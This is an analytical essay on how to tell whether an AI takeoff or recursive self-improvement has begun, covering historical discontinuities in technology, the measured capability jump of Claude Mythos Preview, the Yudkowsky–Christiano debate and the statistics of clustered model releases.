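During 2026 "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, became the fashionable term, though Cunningham lists a 2007 publication by Yudkowsky as an early use. He finds that most terms in this field appear only once, and that RSI is among the few that other writers adopted. In February Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, published a two-part essay called *On Recursive Self-Improvement*. The policy newsletter Transformer also made RSI its lead story, in *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*.

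*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) "erupted on social media" after Anthropic reported in June that Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code. In November OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its own research. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "RSI day at OpenAI" and added, "I think it's their new AGI". The same month, a LessWrong user, invertedpassion (2026), wrote of "a whiff of an imminent RSI in the air" in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*. That uses the term as loosely as people have used "takeoff".

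The newer term has an advantage because it directs attention to something outsiders could measure inside a company. Clark describes 14 metrics, proposed by researchers at the University of Oxford and the research group GovAI, for tracking how far AI companies have automated AI research and how well they oversee it. Cotra's milestones, which Cunningham quotes, depend on what would happen if either the people or the AI stopped work. In AI research, AI would reach "adequacy" when it could just barely keep the research going without people, "parity" when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when the work would go better without the people. Altman offered no comparable test of whether takeoff had started.

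The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) leaves out most of what the older definitions of takeoff measured, including how fast AI is improving and what it is doing outside the laboratory. AI research could run without people and still improve AI slowly, and AI designed by people could still transform the economy.

RSI is ambiguous too. Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system can design its own successor unaided, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories get a compounding boost in productivity. In its June post, Anthropic used the term for the maximalist version and said "We are not there yet". So someone who hears that RSI has begun may think an AI system is designing its own successor, when the speaker means that programmers are getting more done each month.

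The post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* divides the idea differently, into "easy" and "hard" RSI. In easy RSI, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI. In hard RSI, an AI redesigns itself to make better use of computing power or data, while keeping the same memories and goals. Riemer and Peter's objection about fixed weights is somewhat persuasive against an AI that is supposed to change itself as it runs, but it doesn't apply to easy RSI, because a model whose weights never change could still build a better model.

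It is also unclear what the "self" in easy RSI refers to, a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. One model builds another using the company's chips, data and, for now, staff, so the thing that improves is a line of models or perhaps the whole company. "Automated AI research" would be more accurate, and Ball's subtitle for the first part of his essay, "Thoughts on the automation of AI research", was close to that. He returned to the naming of RSI in a later post, which Mowshowitz (2026) discussed in November in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

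Mowshowitz grants that RSI has no single starting moment but still finds it useful to talk about a point when it has clearly begun in earnest. By then, he says, people would be increasingly out of the loop, each advance would bring the next one sooner, and we should expect this to continue for what would previously have been many years of progress. This definition makes speed part of the idea again. But it also includes an expectation about the future, so two people could agree on everything that had happened so far and still disagree about whether RSI had begun.

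### Early warning and confusion

The best argument for using these words loosely is that they get people's attention in time. The commentator daveshap, in *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, complains that nobody has agreed on what the terms mean, but admits that "fast takeoff" is much easier to say than "super-exponential progression of model autonomy". He tried coining a more specific term but found it wasn't "sticky". The tests based on world output may also come too late to serve as a warning, so someone who thinks the danger is near has good reason to speak before anyone can apply those tests.

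This argument works less well for Altman, who said that the takeoff had started but that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". A reader could conclude that the event others had warned about had arrived and was fine. Companies can also gain from saying that their technology is about to improve itself. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in a stock market launch due that same week. Those incentives don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to ask for claims that outsiders can check.

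Loose terms also obscure who disagrees with whom. Altman says that takeoff has started and Naam doubts that a fast one is coming, but both think AI is already helping to improve AI, and both expect rapid progress without a sudden break. They differ on the narrower question of whether progress will keep accelerating. Altman and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both predict a "singularity", but Altman's happens "bit by bit", while Kurzweil's involves an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress.

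The confusion goes back years on LessWrong. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says the labels "slow" and "fast" have caused many wasted arguments in which people talked past each other. It adds that policymakers might learn the same labels as they begin to follow AI.

In a February 2026 essay, Ball gave an early warning in plain terms, writing that America's leading AI companies had begun to automate large fractions of their research and engineering and that the pace would increase during the year. Anyone with access to the companies could check both statements, and a legislator could understand them without learning technical terms. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* recommended the essay under the words "The intelligence explosion has begun".

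## Jumps, changes of slope, and fast but smooth growth

Whether AI progress has jumped is easier to check than whether a takeoff has begun, because researchers can express the size of a jump in years. The usual way of doing so comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of technologies such as ships, bridges and explosives that the group last revised in 2020. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend predicted, and gives its size as the number of years by which the progress came early:

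size of jump = (new value − value the old trend predicted) ÷ old yearly rate

Suppose that a technology scored 600 five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now scores 800. The trend predicted 610, so the technology is 190 units above it, a jump of 95 years at the old rate. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then gains a century's worth at once, the jump is zero, because it has only returned to the trend. For exponential trends, the comparison uses ratios. If a quantity doubles every year and reaches eight times its predicted value, it is three doublings, or three years, ahead of the trend.

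The same calculation works for a capabilities index. If the index has been rising by 15 points a year and a new model scores 10 points above the trend, the jump equals 10/15 of a year, or eight months, of progress at the earlier rate.

### What AI Impacts found in the history of technology

AI Impacts counts an advance as a jump only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as a large jump if it equals at least a hundred. Its researchers collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps from colleagues, online questions and a bounty, then looked for historical data on each. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they recalculated the earlier rate of progress for every data point, assuming the trend was linear or exponential unless the data clearly had another shape. A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning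 a clear break from a well-established trend.

Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained a large one. Twelve contained a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of those jumps. These proportions are probably much too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even in this sample, a trend had a large, robust jump only about once in a thousand years, though such jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

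The nuclear bomb was the biggest robust jump of modern times. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

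The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a jump of about 350 years in the speed of crossing, though aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of a record-breaking liner, but it couldn't fly far enough. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, and when their range reached the 1,600 miles or so needed, the record reflected all that improvement at once. Grace thinks someone watching rockets in the 1950s could have predicted a similar jump. A missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel extremely fast, so the first one with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin.

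AI Impacts also studied two cases from AI and found no ten-year jump in either. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program often remembered as a sudden breakthrough, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Computer chess ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a single result that was four years ahead of trend stands out on the chart.

### How the choice of metric or curve can create a jump

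The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, for which there are good records. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, the curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, which in this case was the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and none of the navy's own ships was as much as ten years early. Nobody had to change the data to shrink a 400-year jump to about a decade. (Ship sizes did not go on following the hyperbola either, since on many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.)

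The conclusion that the bomb was a jump depends much less on the choice of curve. Using Grace's rounded figures, the jump equals more than 5,000 years of progress on an exponential curve and about 3 million years on a straight line, so it is enormous either way.

Whether a record counts as a jump also depends on how far back the trend goes. No car was ten years ahead of the trend across the whole history of land speed records, but four were 12 to 25 years ahead of trends based on shorter, steeper stretches of it.

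Changing the metric can have the same effect. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram but not clearly an advance in energy per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of over 2,000 years for a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

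The Paris Gun fits a pattern in AI Impacts' data. Trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. AI benchmarks often measure features too, in that a high score is desirable but isn't what users ultimately want. A jump on a single benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than a jump on a broad index. Either is more convincing if whoever reports it chose the metric and the curve before the new model appeared.

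### A jump or a steeper slope

A trend can also change slope without jumping. The table below shows two versions of the index that rises by 15 points a year. One jumps by 10 points and then continues at the old rate, while the other has no jump but starts to rise twice as fast.

| Months since the change | Old trend | Jump of 10 points, old slope | No jump, double slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
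| 8 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 16 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| 24 | 130 | 140 | 160 |

Someone who tests a model only at month 8 gets 120 either way and can't tell which change has happened. By month 24, the version that jumped is still eight months ahead of the old trend, while the one with the steeper slope is two years ahead. The steeper slope matters much more in the long run because its lead keeps growing, even though no single model on it would attract much attention.

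Jumps and changes of slope often come together. In 1986, physicists found a material that could superconduct, or carry current without resistance, at a temperature 26 years ahead of trend. A related material found the next year was 140 years ahead. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Of the 38 trends in the study, 15 had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to watch for faster progress.

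Progress can also be dangerously fast without a jump or a change of slope. Suppose that the length of task AI can do without supervision doubles every three months, and that a government needs two years to write and pass a law. The length would double eight times in that period, so a law drafted for AI that can do a day's work would come into force when AI could do about a year's work. The law would be out of date even though anyone could have predicted this from a chart. By comparison, a one-time jump equal to eight months of progress on the same trend would multiply the task length by about six.

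### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented candidate for a recent jump in AI is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public. For about two years, the scores of Anthropic's best models on its own version of the ECI had followed a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored above that line. Anthropic's version includes many internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

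Anthropic measured how much the trend had steepened by fitting one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where it started. The highest ratio comes from starting the second line at Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, so it depends almost entirely on one new model. Anthropic warned that the error bars were large, that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well, and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower its score.

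The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used that highest ratio. Two months at 4.28 times the old speed amounts to 8.6 months of progress. Two months of progress were expected in that time anyway, so the jump by AI Impacts' measure is 6.6 months. The post also estimates the gain more directly by reading the two models' scores off Anthropic's chart. They differed by about 8 points, or six months of progress at the old rate, so by this estimate the jump is only about four months.

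A reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the technical document for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rises by 13.6 points a year, which is a jump of just over five months. This is the best of the three estimates because it measures the distance from the line directly and doesn't depend on a slope drawn through one new model.

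The dates are also uncertain. Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview, so it may have announced the model earlier in development than usual. If so, part of the jump comes from the timing of the announcement.

According to the post, if the steeper slope lasted, task lengths would double every month, and by the end of 2026 AI would be completing tasks that take a person more than five years. The post called this unlikely and said that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. The next model of its class, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June and sells to the public as Fable 5, scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, against 158.9 for Mythos Preview. That gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks is close to the 2.3 points expected from the old slope and far below the more than 11 points expected from the steepest of Anthropic's new slopes.

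Anthropic concluded that its models were on the same trend line as before, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". That seems right, though each score is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction. The result rules out a fourfold speed-up much more firmly than a doubling. The next model gave no sign of a new bend. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that its score was right on the "Mythos-era trend". These results cover only Anthropic's models, not the industry's trend since 2024.

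Even the jump might disappear with a different choice of trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos Preview was no break in the trend after allowing for the time that had passed and for Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models, though he added that this ability was effectively a break in itself. Opus 4.7 supports his view. It scored only about 1 point above the old line, and in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* he took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its size. A chart of the best AI in existence still shows a jump, even if a chart of what AI can do at a given size might not. The chart of the best AI is more relevant to people worried about the harm such AI could do to them.

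Tests of task length don't settle whether Mythos Preview was a jump. If the jump on Anthropic's index carried over to METR's time horizon, Mythos Preview should have handled tasks of about 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6. METR tested an early version and reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, too few to measure a model this capable. The range is consistent with no jump, or with one about as large as the jump on the index.

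### A jump in exploiting flaws, but not clearly in finding them

Most of the alarm about Mythos Preview concerned its use as a hacking tool. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguished between two steps an attacker has to complete, finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had called the two models equally good, partly because they used scores for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others compared them on benchmarks where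 both models scored near the maximum.

The seven-month figure excludes the progress that the trend predicted, so the right comparison is with the five-month jump on Anthropic's general index, not the 8.6 months in the blog post. The two jumps are about the same size, given how uncertain both are. Hacking skill may simply have advanced along with other capabilities.

The numbers for finding flaws look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, some of which were using Mythos Preview to secure their software, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and a weaker model with the same funding might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data,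 had already checked their code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that the size of the advance depended on the test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported "continued improvement" on self-contained hacking puzzles and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps.

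### Why a small jump can matter

Mythos Preview's jump of seven months is very small by historical standards. The smallest jump that AI Impacts counts is about ten years, and the nuclear bomb's was about 7,000 years. If AI Impacts added Mythos Preview to its study today, it would not count it as a discontinuity.

The comparison is partly unfair, because measuring jumps in years makes them look small in any field that is already moving fast. If task lengths double every three months, a ten-year jump is forty doublings, or roughly a trillionfold increase. Starting from 12 hours, such a jump would produce AI that could do in one go a task that would take a person more than a billion years. So we learn very little from the fact that AI has never jumped by ten years on such a trend. It is better to compare the size of the jump with the time people need to respond to it.

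For software security, that time is short. Someone has to find a flaw, write a repair and get it installed on every affected machine. Epoch AI thinks that wide access to models like Mythos Preview would force people to do all this much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Seven months is a long time to lose from that preparation, and Anthropic restricted the model's release to try to recover some of it.

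After years of gradual improvement, a modest advance can also make a model suddenly useful for a task. Epoch AI notes that earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into full control of a program, whereas Mythos Preview often could. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, called this "a dangerous threshold effect". A test that records only success or failure can exaggerate such a change, but the difference between an exploit that works and one that nearly works also matters a great deal to attackers.

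### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

A jump of a few months is far smaller than the one Yudkowsky expects, in which AI goes from fairly unimpressive to far more capable than people, perhaps within hours. Christiano expects no such jump, and the two debated this on Discord in September 2021.

Christiano argues that for most things people want to do, a slightly worse version is easier to achieve. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will produce it first. So before AI can transform the world, slightly weaker AI should already be changing it a great deal. He applies this to recursive self-improvement too, and expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is excellent at it.

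Yudkowsky's main historical example is still the gap in ability between people and chimpanzees, which appeared very quickly by evolutionary standards. General intelligence might therefore depend on some ingredient that makes a sudden difference once it is in place. Christiano gives this some weight, but answers that evolution was selecting for reproduction, not intelligence, so there were large unexploited gains when intelligence happened to help with reproduction. Scott Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to hire anyone to sell them. Its sales will leap when it opens a sales department, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake, and AI companies are working on intelligence directly.

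Yudkowsky objects that this assumes everyone can see the route to powerful AI and is already spending heavily on it. He thinks very valuable ideas are often neglected, and cites the world's failure to prepare for Covid-19 and years of poor decisions at Japan's central bank. The first AI project to find such an idea could pull far ahead.

They also draw different lessons from the history of technology. Christiano thinks it supports his view because the first version of an invention usually works badly and has little effect. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that physics does not guarantee this pattern. He thought people could estimate what the first atomic bomb would do by studying nuclear chain reactions, not the record of early steam engines and telescopes. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that the bomb was a jump but said that it relied on entirely new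 physics, which gave people a reason to expect one in advance. He saw nothing comparable in AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argued that physics was not the only cause of the bomb's suddenness, since someone also had to learn to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity.

Others on Yudkowsky's side answer that crude early versions may not give anyone a useful warning. Cars existed for years before they were good enough to replace horses, and until then most people could safely ignore them. This argument is fair for economic effects but weaker for ability, because anyone who had timed the early cars could have seen them improve.

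The frequency of jumps in past technologies gives a rough starting estimate for AI. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, surveyed technologies without selecting those that seemed likely to contain jumps, and put the rate of jumps at 24 percent. Shah thought the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps 5 percent, before allowing for the chance that his whole approach was wrong. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that the group had seen no convincing argument for expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, but it treats the question as open.

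Events since 2021 fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Many companies now spend heavily on similar methods, and the leading ones overtake each other within weeks. Even the most striking advance of early 2026 was only about five to seven months ahead of trend. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it seems, because he expects a leap at a threshold that AI may not have reached, and both men would predict years of smooth progress before it. If one company leapt several years ahead of trend on a broad index, and its rivals could not explain or copy the leap, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The strongest evidence for Christiano's would be if AI took over nearly all AI research and the trend still showed no leap.

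## The argument from many releases at once

In April 2022, a user of the online forum LessWrong read one week's AI papers and concluded in *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) that there was a more than 30 percent chance we were in the "crunch-time section of a short-timelines world". ("Timelines" are forecasts of when AGI will arrive.) In that case, AI systems would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years.

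The post linked to three Google projects. PaLM was a language model with 540 billion weights that could explain jokes. SayCan was a robot system that could act on a loosely worded request such as "throw away the apple". Its language model suggested small steps, like picking up the apple and going to the bin, and a second system estimated the robot's chance of completing each one. Socratic Models got separate models for text, images and sound to work together by passing text between them. The author thought researchers might well be able to combine such pieces into an agent that could make long-term decisions.

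The author wanted the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to "pull the fire alarm". The plan was for them all to switch to warning AI experts that time was short, and then push for limits on computing power.

Within days the author retracted the post as "rash and ill-conceived". Commenters had pointed out that it contained no real plan, and one feared that an alarm would mostly lead to hasty government policies. The author stood by the probability but no longer thought an alarm would produce a well-organised response, and doubted that AGI built in this way would quickly FOOM. The post's earlier title had announced a fast takeoff. When a commenter asked why the papers were evidence for a fast takeoff rather than a slow one, the author agreed that the term was wrong and that the papers were better evidence for short timelines. The author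 explained in a footnote that AI might become extremely dangerous through human research alone.

Two critics, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), offered in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by the start of 2026. The milestones ranged from high scores on academic tests to a robot that could wash dishes and put them away. The post's author offered to take the bet. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

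Later comments on the post were more favorable. One called the alarm "entirely warranted", even if the plan was not. Three years on, another said the post had been right and its critics wrong, since the critics had lost their bets. The lost bets show that AI improved faster than the critics expected, but they are weak evidence about takeoff, because Barnett had said at the time that he didn't believe in a fast takeoff and saw a "huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. They also don't show that the timing of the papers mattered. If Google had published the same three results over six months, the case for short timelines would have been about as strong.

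### The argument in four steps

People who see a cluster of releases and conclude that a takeoff has begun rarely set out their reasoning in full. It seems to go like this:

1. Many new capabilities appeared within a short time.
2. If progress were gradual, that would be very unlikely.
3. So a common cause probably lies behind them, a sudden jump in what AI can do.
4. That jump is the beginning of a takeoff.

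A commenter on the April 2022 post came close to this version, suggesting that the surprise might be that so many independent events coincided when this was unlikely. Whether a jump implies a takeoff depends on the definition of takeoff, and a jump of a few months, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, would satisfy none of the definitions. But the argument may fail at an earlier step, because a week with many releases can contain few new capabilities, and such weeks may be common when progress is gradual.

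### What a busy week contains

The week of GPT-4's release, in March 2023, is probably the most famous example. According to BuzzFeed News, on Tuesday Google announced AI features for Gmail and its office software and let other companies build on one of its models, Anthropic launched Claude, and OpenAI launched GPT-4. On Thursday, Microsoft announced AI features for Office. The same week, Midjourney released a new version of its image generator, and Stanford University released a model built on Meta's technology.

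Only some of this was new capability. Google's features for Gmail and Docs were not yet available, Microsoft's came from its partnership with OpenAI, and Stanford had adapted an existing model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), a study of how bond markets react to AI news, lists 47 major language model releases by eight companies between November 2022 and August 2025. Only two of them, GPT-4 and Claude, fall in that week.

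The count shrinks even more for a week in May 2025. Axios' *AI race goes supersonic in milestone-packed week* (2025) covered a "torrent of major announcements", including about a hundred from Google's developer conference, but the other items included OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of a hardware company, its plan for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and a report that Apple intended to sell smart glasses by the end of 2026. Björkegren's list has one entry for that week, Anthropic's Claude 4, though it omits video models such as Google's Veo 3, which impressed many people.

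The new capabilities in a cluster may also be older than they look. Alex Irpan, who worked on SayCan, called the same April 2022 period a busy week for deep learning but said his team had been developing the robot system for about a year. Before GPT-4 launched, the legal software company Casetext had spent more than six months working with OpenAI on a product that used the model.

Releases can also look clustered or spread out depending on which date is used for each model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download, recommends recording the release of a model's weights separately from its announcement. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later, so the two dates fall in different weeks.

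The count for December 2024 depends on how releases are dated. Björkegren lists four major releases that month, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI also announced o3 on 20 December, but Björkegren uses its release date, 16 April 2025. Counting o3 from its announcement would raise the December total to five. Also counting o1 from its September preview would bring the total back to four.

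### How often chance produces a busy week

Suppose that companies launch models independently of one another, at an average of *m* launches a week. The chance of exactly *k* launches in a given week is then

*m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) ÷ *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. This is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for events such as phone calls arriving at an exchange. Adding up the chances for four launches, five launches and so on gives the frequency of busy weeks.

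| Launches a year | Average per week | Calendar weeks with four or more launches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 | One in about 29 years |
| 62 | 1.19 | 1.7 a year |
| 84 | 1.61 | 4.2 a year |

Roughly tripling the launch rate, from 20 to 62 a year, makes busy weeks about fifty times as common. Someone used to the lower rate would be astonished by the higher one, even though only the number of launches had changed.

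A cluster can also start on any day of the week. If any seven consecutive days count, four launches share a seven-day period about once in nine years at the lower rate and nearly four times a year at 62 launches a year. People who pick out the most remarkable week in a year's news are searching all of these periods.

Which row of the table applies depends on what counts as a launch. Björkegren's 47 releases average about 17 or 18 a year. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) has a much broader count, with 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Software compiled that report from a public tracker of ten companies' language models, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. On the broader count, busy weeks would have been rare in 2023 and routine by 2025.

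That fits with how journalists' reactions changed. In September 2024, after Google, Meta, OpenAI and the research institute AI2 had all released models within several days, *The furious pace of AI model releases underscores AI's rapid progress* (Lazzaro, 2024) said that such weeks used to make news but had become almost humdrum. It added that many of the releases were new versions with incremental improvements.

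The major releases on Björkegren's list don't bunch together more than chance would predict. No seven-day period contains four releases. Four calendar weeks contain two each, while chance predicts about six weeks with two or more. The difference could easily be luck, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if major models arrived in bursts. One likely reason is that a company seldom launches a major model the week after launching another, which spreads the dates out. But the list stops in August 2025, before the cluster that has attracted the most attention.

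### Companies choose their dates

The Poisson calculation assumes that companies ignore each other, but they have good reasons not to. Jake Heller, Casetext's chief executive, told BuzzFeed News that the timing of the announcements in March 2023 was no accident. He said the companies "all got wind that each other was moving" and decided to go at the same time. Heller was a partner of OpenAI and took no part in the other companies' decisions, so his account is partly inference, though it is more direct than most evidence about release dates.

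Conferences also bunch announcements together. Google and Anthropic both held developer conferences during the May 2025 week, and companies save up news for such events. Axios concluded that the week was "as much a competition to steal headlines" as a major advance. A commenter on the April 2022 post suggested that academic conferences have the same effect. Others couldn't find a deadline that would explain the week the post described, although submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, were about to open.

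Same-day launches are limited evidence of rivalry, because some would happen by chance. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, the same day that OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss. But 47 releases scattered at random over Björkegren's period would produce about one same-day pair, and his list has exactly one, GPT-4 and Claude. The launches of February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models within minutes of each other, are harder to attribute to chance. If each company had picked a random moment in an eight-hour working day, the chance of a gap under ten minutes would be about 4 percent. Even this isn't conclusive, since both companies may prefer to release at the same hour of the morning.

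The releases of late 2025 are the most interesting case because all four models came from leading companies. Zero Shot Press' *The Model Avalanche* (2026), a chapter of an online book, calls the 24 days from 17 November the densest cluster of frontier releases in AI history and the real turning point in AI progress. It argues that four laboratories had independently built models that crossed a threshold of practical usefulness.

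There is less evidence here that rivals reacted to one another, though xAI clearly had some choice about when to announce Grok 4.1. It had been quietly giving the model to some users since 1 November and announced it on the 17th, a day before Google announced Gemini 3. The book's list of five releases puts Deep Think, Google's extended-reasoning version, under 4 December, when subscribers got it, but Google had announced it with Gemini 3 on 18 November.

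If a common jump in capability lay behind the cluster of releases, it should be visible in the models' scores. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0. Of the later models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4, GPT-5.2 scored 153.8, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6, slightly below GPT-5. (Epoch AI gives no score for Grok 4.1.) The best score therefore rose by nearly 4 points in four months. At the rate Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, 14 points a year, it would have risen by nearly 5. There is no sign of a jump in these scores, though each is uncertain by several points and the index may miss improvements in reliability that programmers noticed.

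What followed the March 2023 week also counts against the idea that a takeoff began then. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for roughly a year, the longest lead of any model. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. If the industry had begun to improve explosively, another model should have overtaken GPT-4 much sooner.

### How far a cluster should change someone's mind

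Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the change:

new odds of takeoff = old odds × (chance of a cluster if a takeoff has begun ÷ chance of a cluster if progress is gradual)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a takeoff has begun, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a cluster of releases has probability 0.9 if a takeoff has begun and 0.6 if progress is gradual. Seeing a cluster multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, giving 1 to 6, or about 14 percent. The cluster is only weak evidence for a takeoff, because it would probably have happened anyway.

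The figure of 0.6 is a reasonable guess for recent years. With 62 independent launches a year, a given six months has a 58 percent chance of including at least one calendar week with four or more. If there were only 20 independent launches a year, the chance would be 1.7 percent, and the same cluster would be strong evidence, raising a 10 percent belief to about 85 percent.

Even in that world, modest rivalry between companies would weaken the argument considerably. If rivalry had a one-in-five chance of crowding launches into one week in any six months, the chance of a cluster under gradual progress would rise from 1.7 to about 21 percent. The belief would then go from 10 percent to 32 percent, not 85. Even without doing any arithmetic, it is easy to make this mistake by assuming that a cluster must come from either luck or a breakthrough, and forgetting that companies react to each other's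 launches.

The same high launch rate and the same competition could have produced several clusters of releases, so each cluster should not count as fresh evidence of a takeoff. Counting five clusters that way, with each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would raise a 10 percent belief to about 46 percent. Once someone knows that busy weeks are common without a takeoff, another busy week should barely change their mind. An unusually quiet half-year would be informative, though. With the probabilities above, the absence of any cluster would lower a 10 percent belief to under 3 percent.

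The figure of 0.9 suits a takeoff that unfolds over months or years across many companies, but not Vinge's hard takeoff. If a cluster of releases had a 50 percent chance of coming before a hard takeoff, seeing one would lower a 10 percent belief in a hard takeoff to between 8 and 9 percent.

Investors don't appear to treat a typical release as a sign of extreme change. In theory, long-term interest rates should rise if people come to expect enormous wealth or human extinction, because both make saving less worthwhile. Björkegren found that long-term US government bond yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around models with downloadable weights. The average change across all releases was close to zero. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is small and other news might explain the movements. Investors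 could also have changed their minds between releases, or they could be wrong.

### Breadth and a rising launch rate

A defender of the argument could reasonably answer that it rests on the variety of the advances, not the number of launches in a week. In April 2022, AI got better at explaining jokes, planning a robot's movements and, with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, drawing pictures. Gains across such different tasks should be much less likely to coincide by chance than the launches of four new chatbots.

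This is a better argument. Suppose that five unrelated abilities each have a 20 percent chance of improving sharply in a given quarter. If they were independent, all five would do so together only once in about 3,000 quarters, so seeing it happen would be strong evidence that they weren't independent. But a common cause could be gradual rather than a sudden jump. The three Google results all relied on language models, and a steadily improving component can raise many abilities together.

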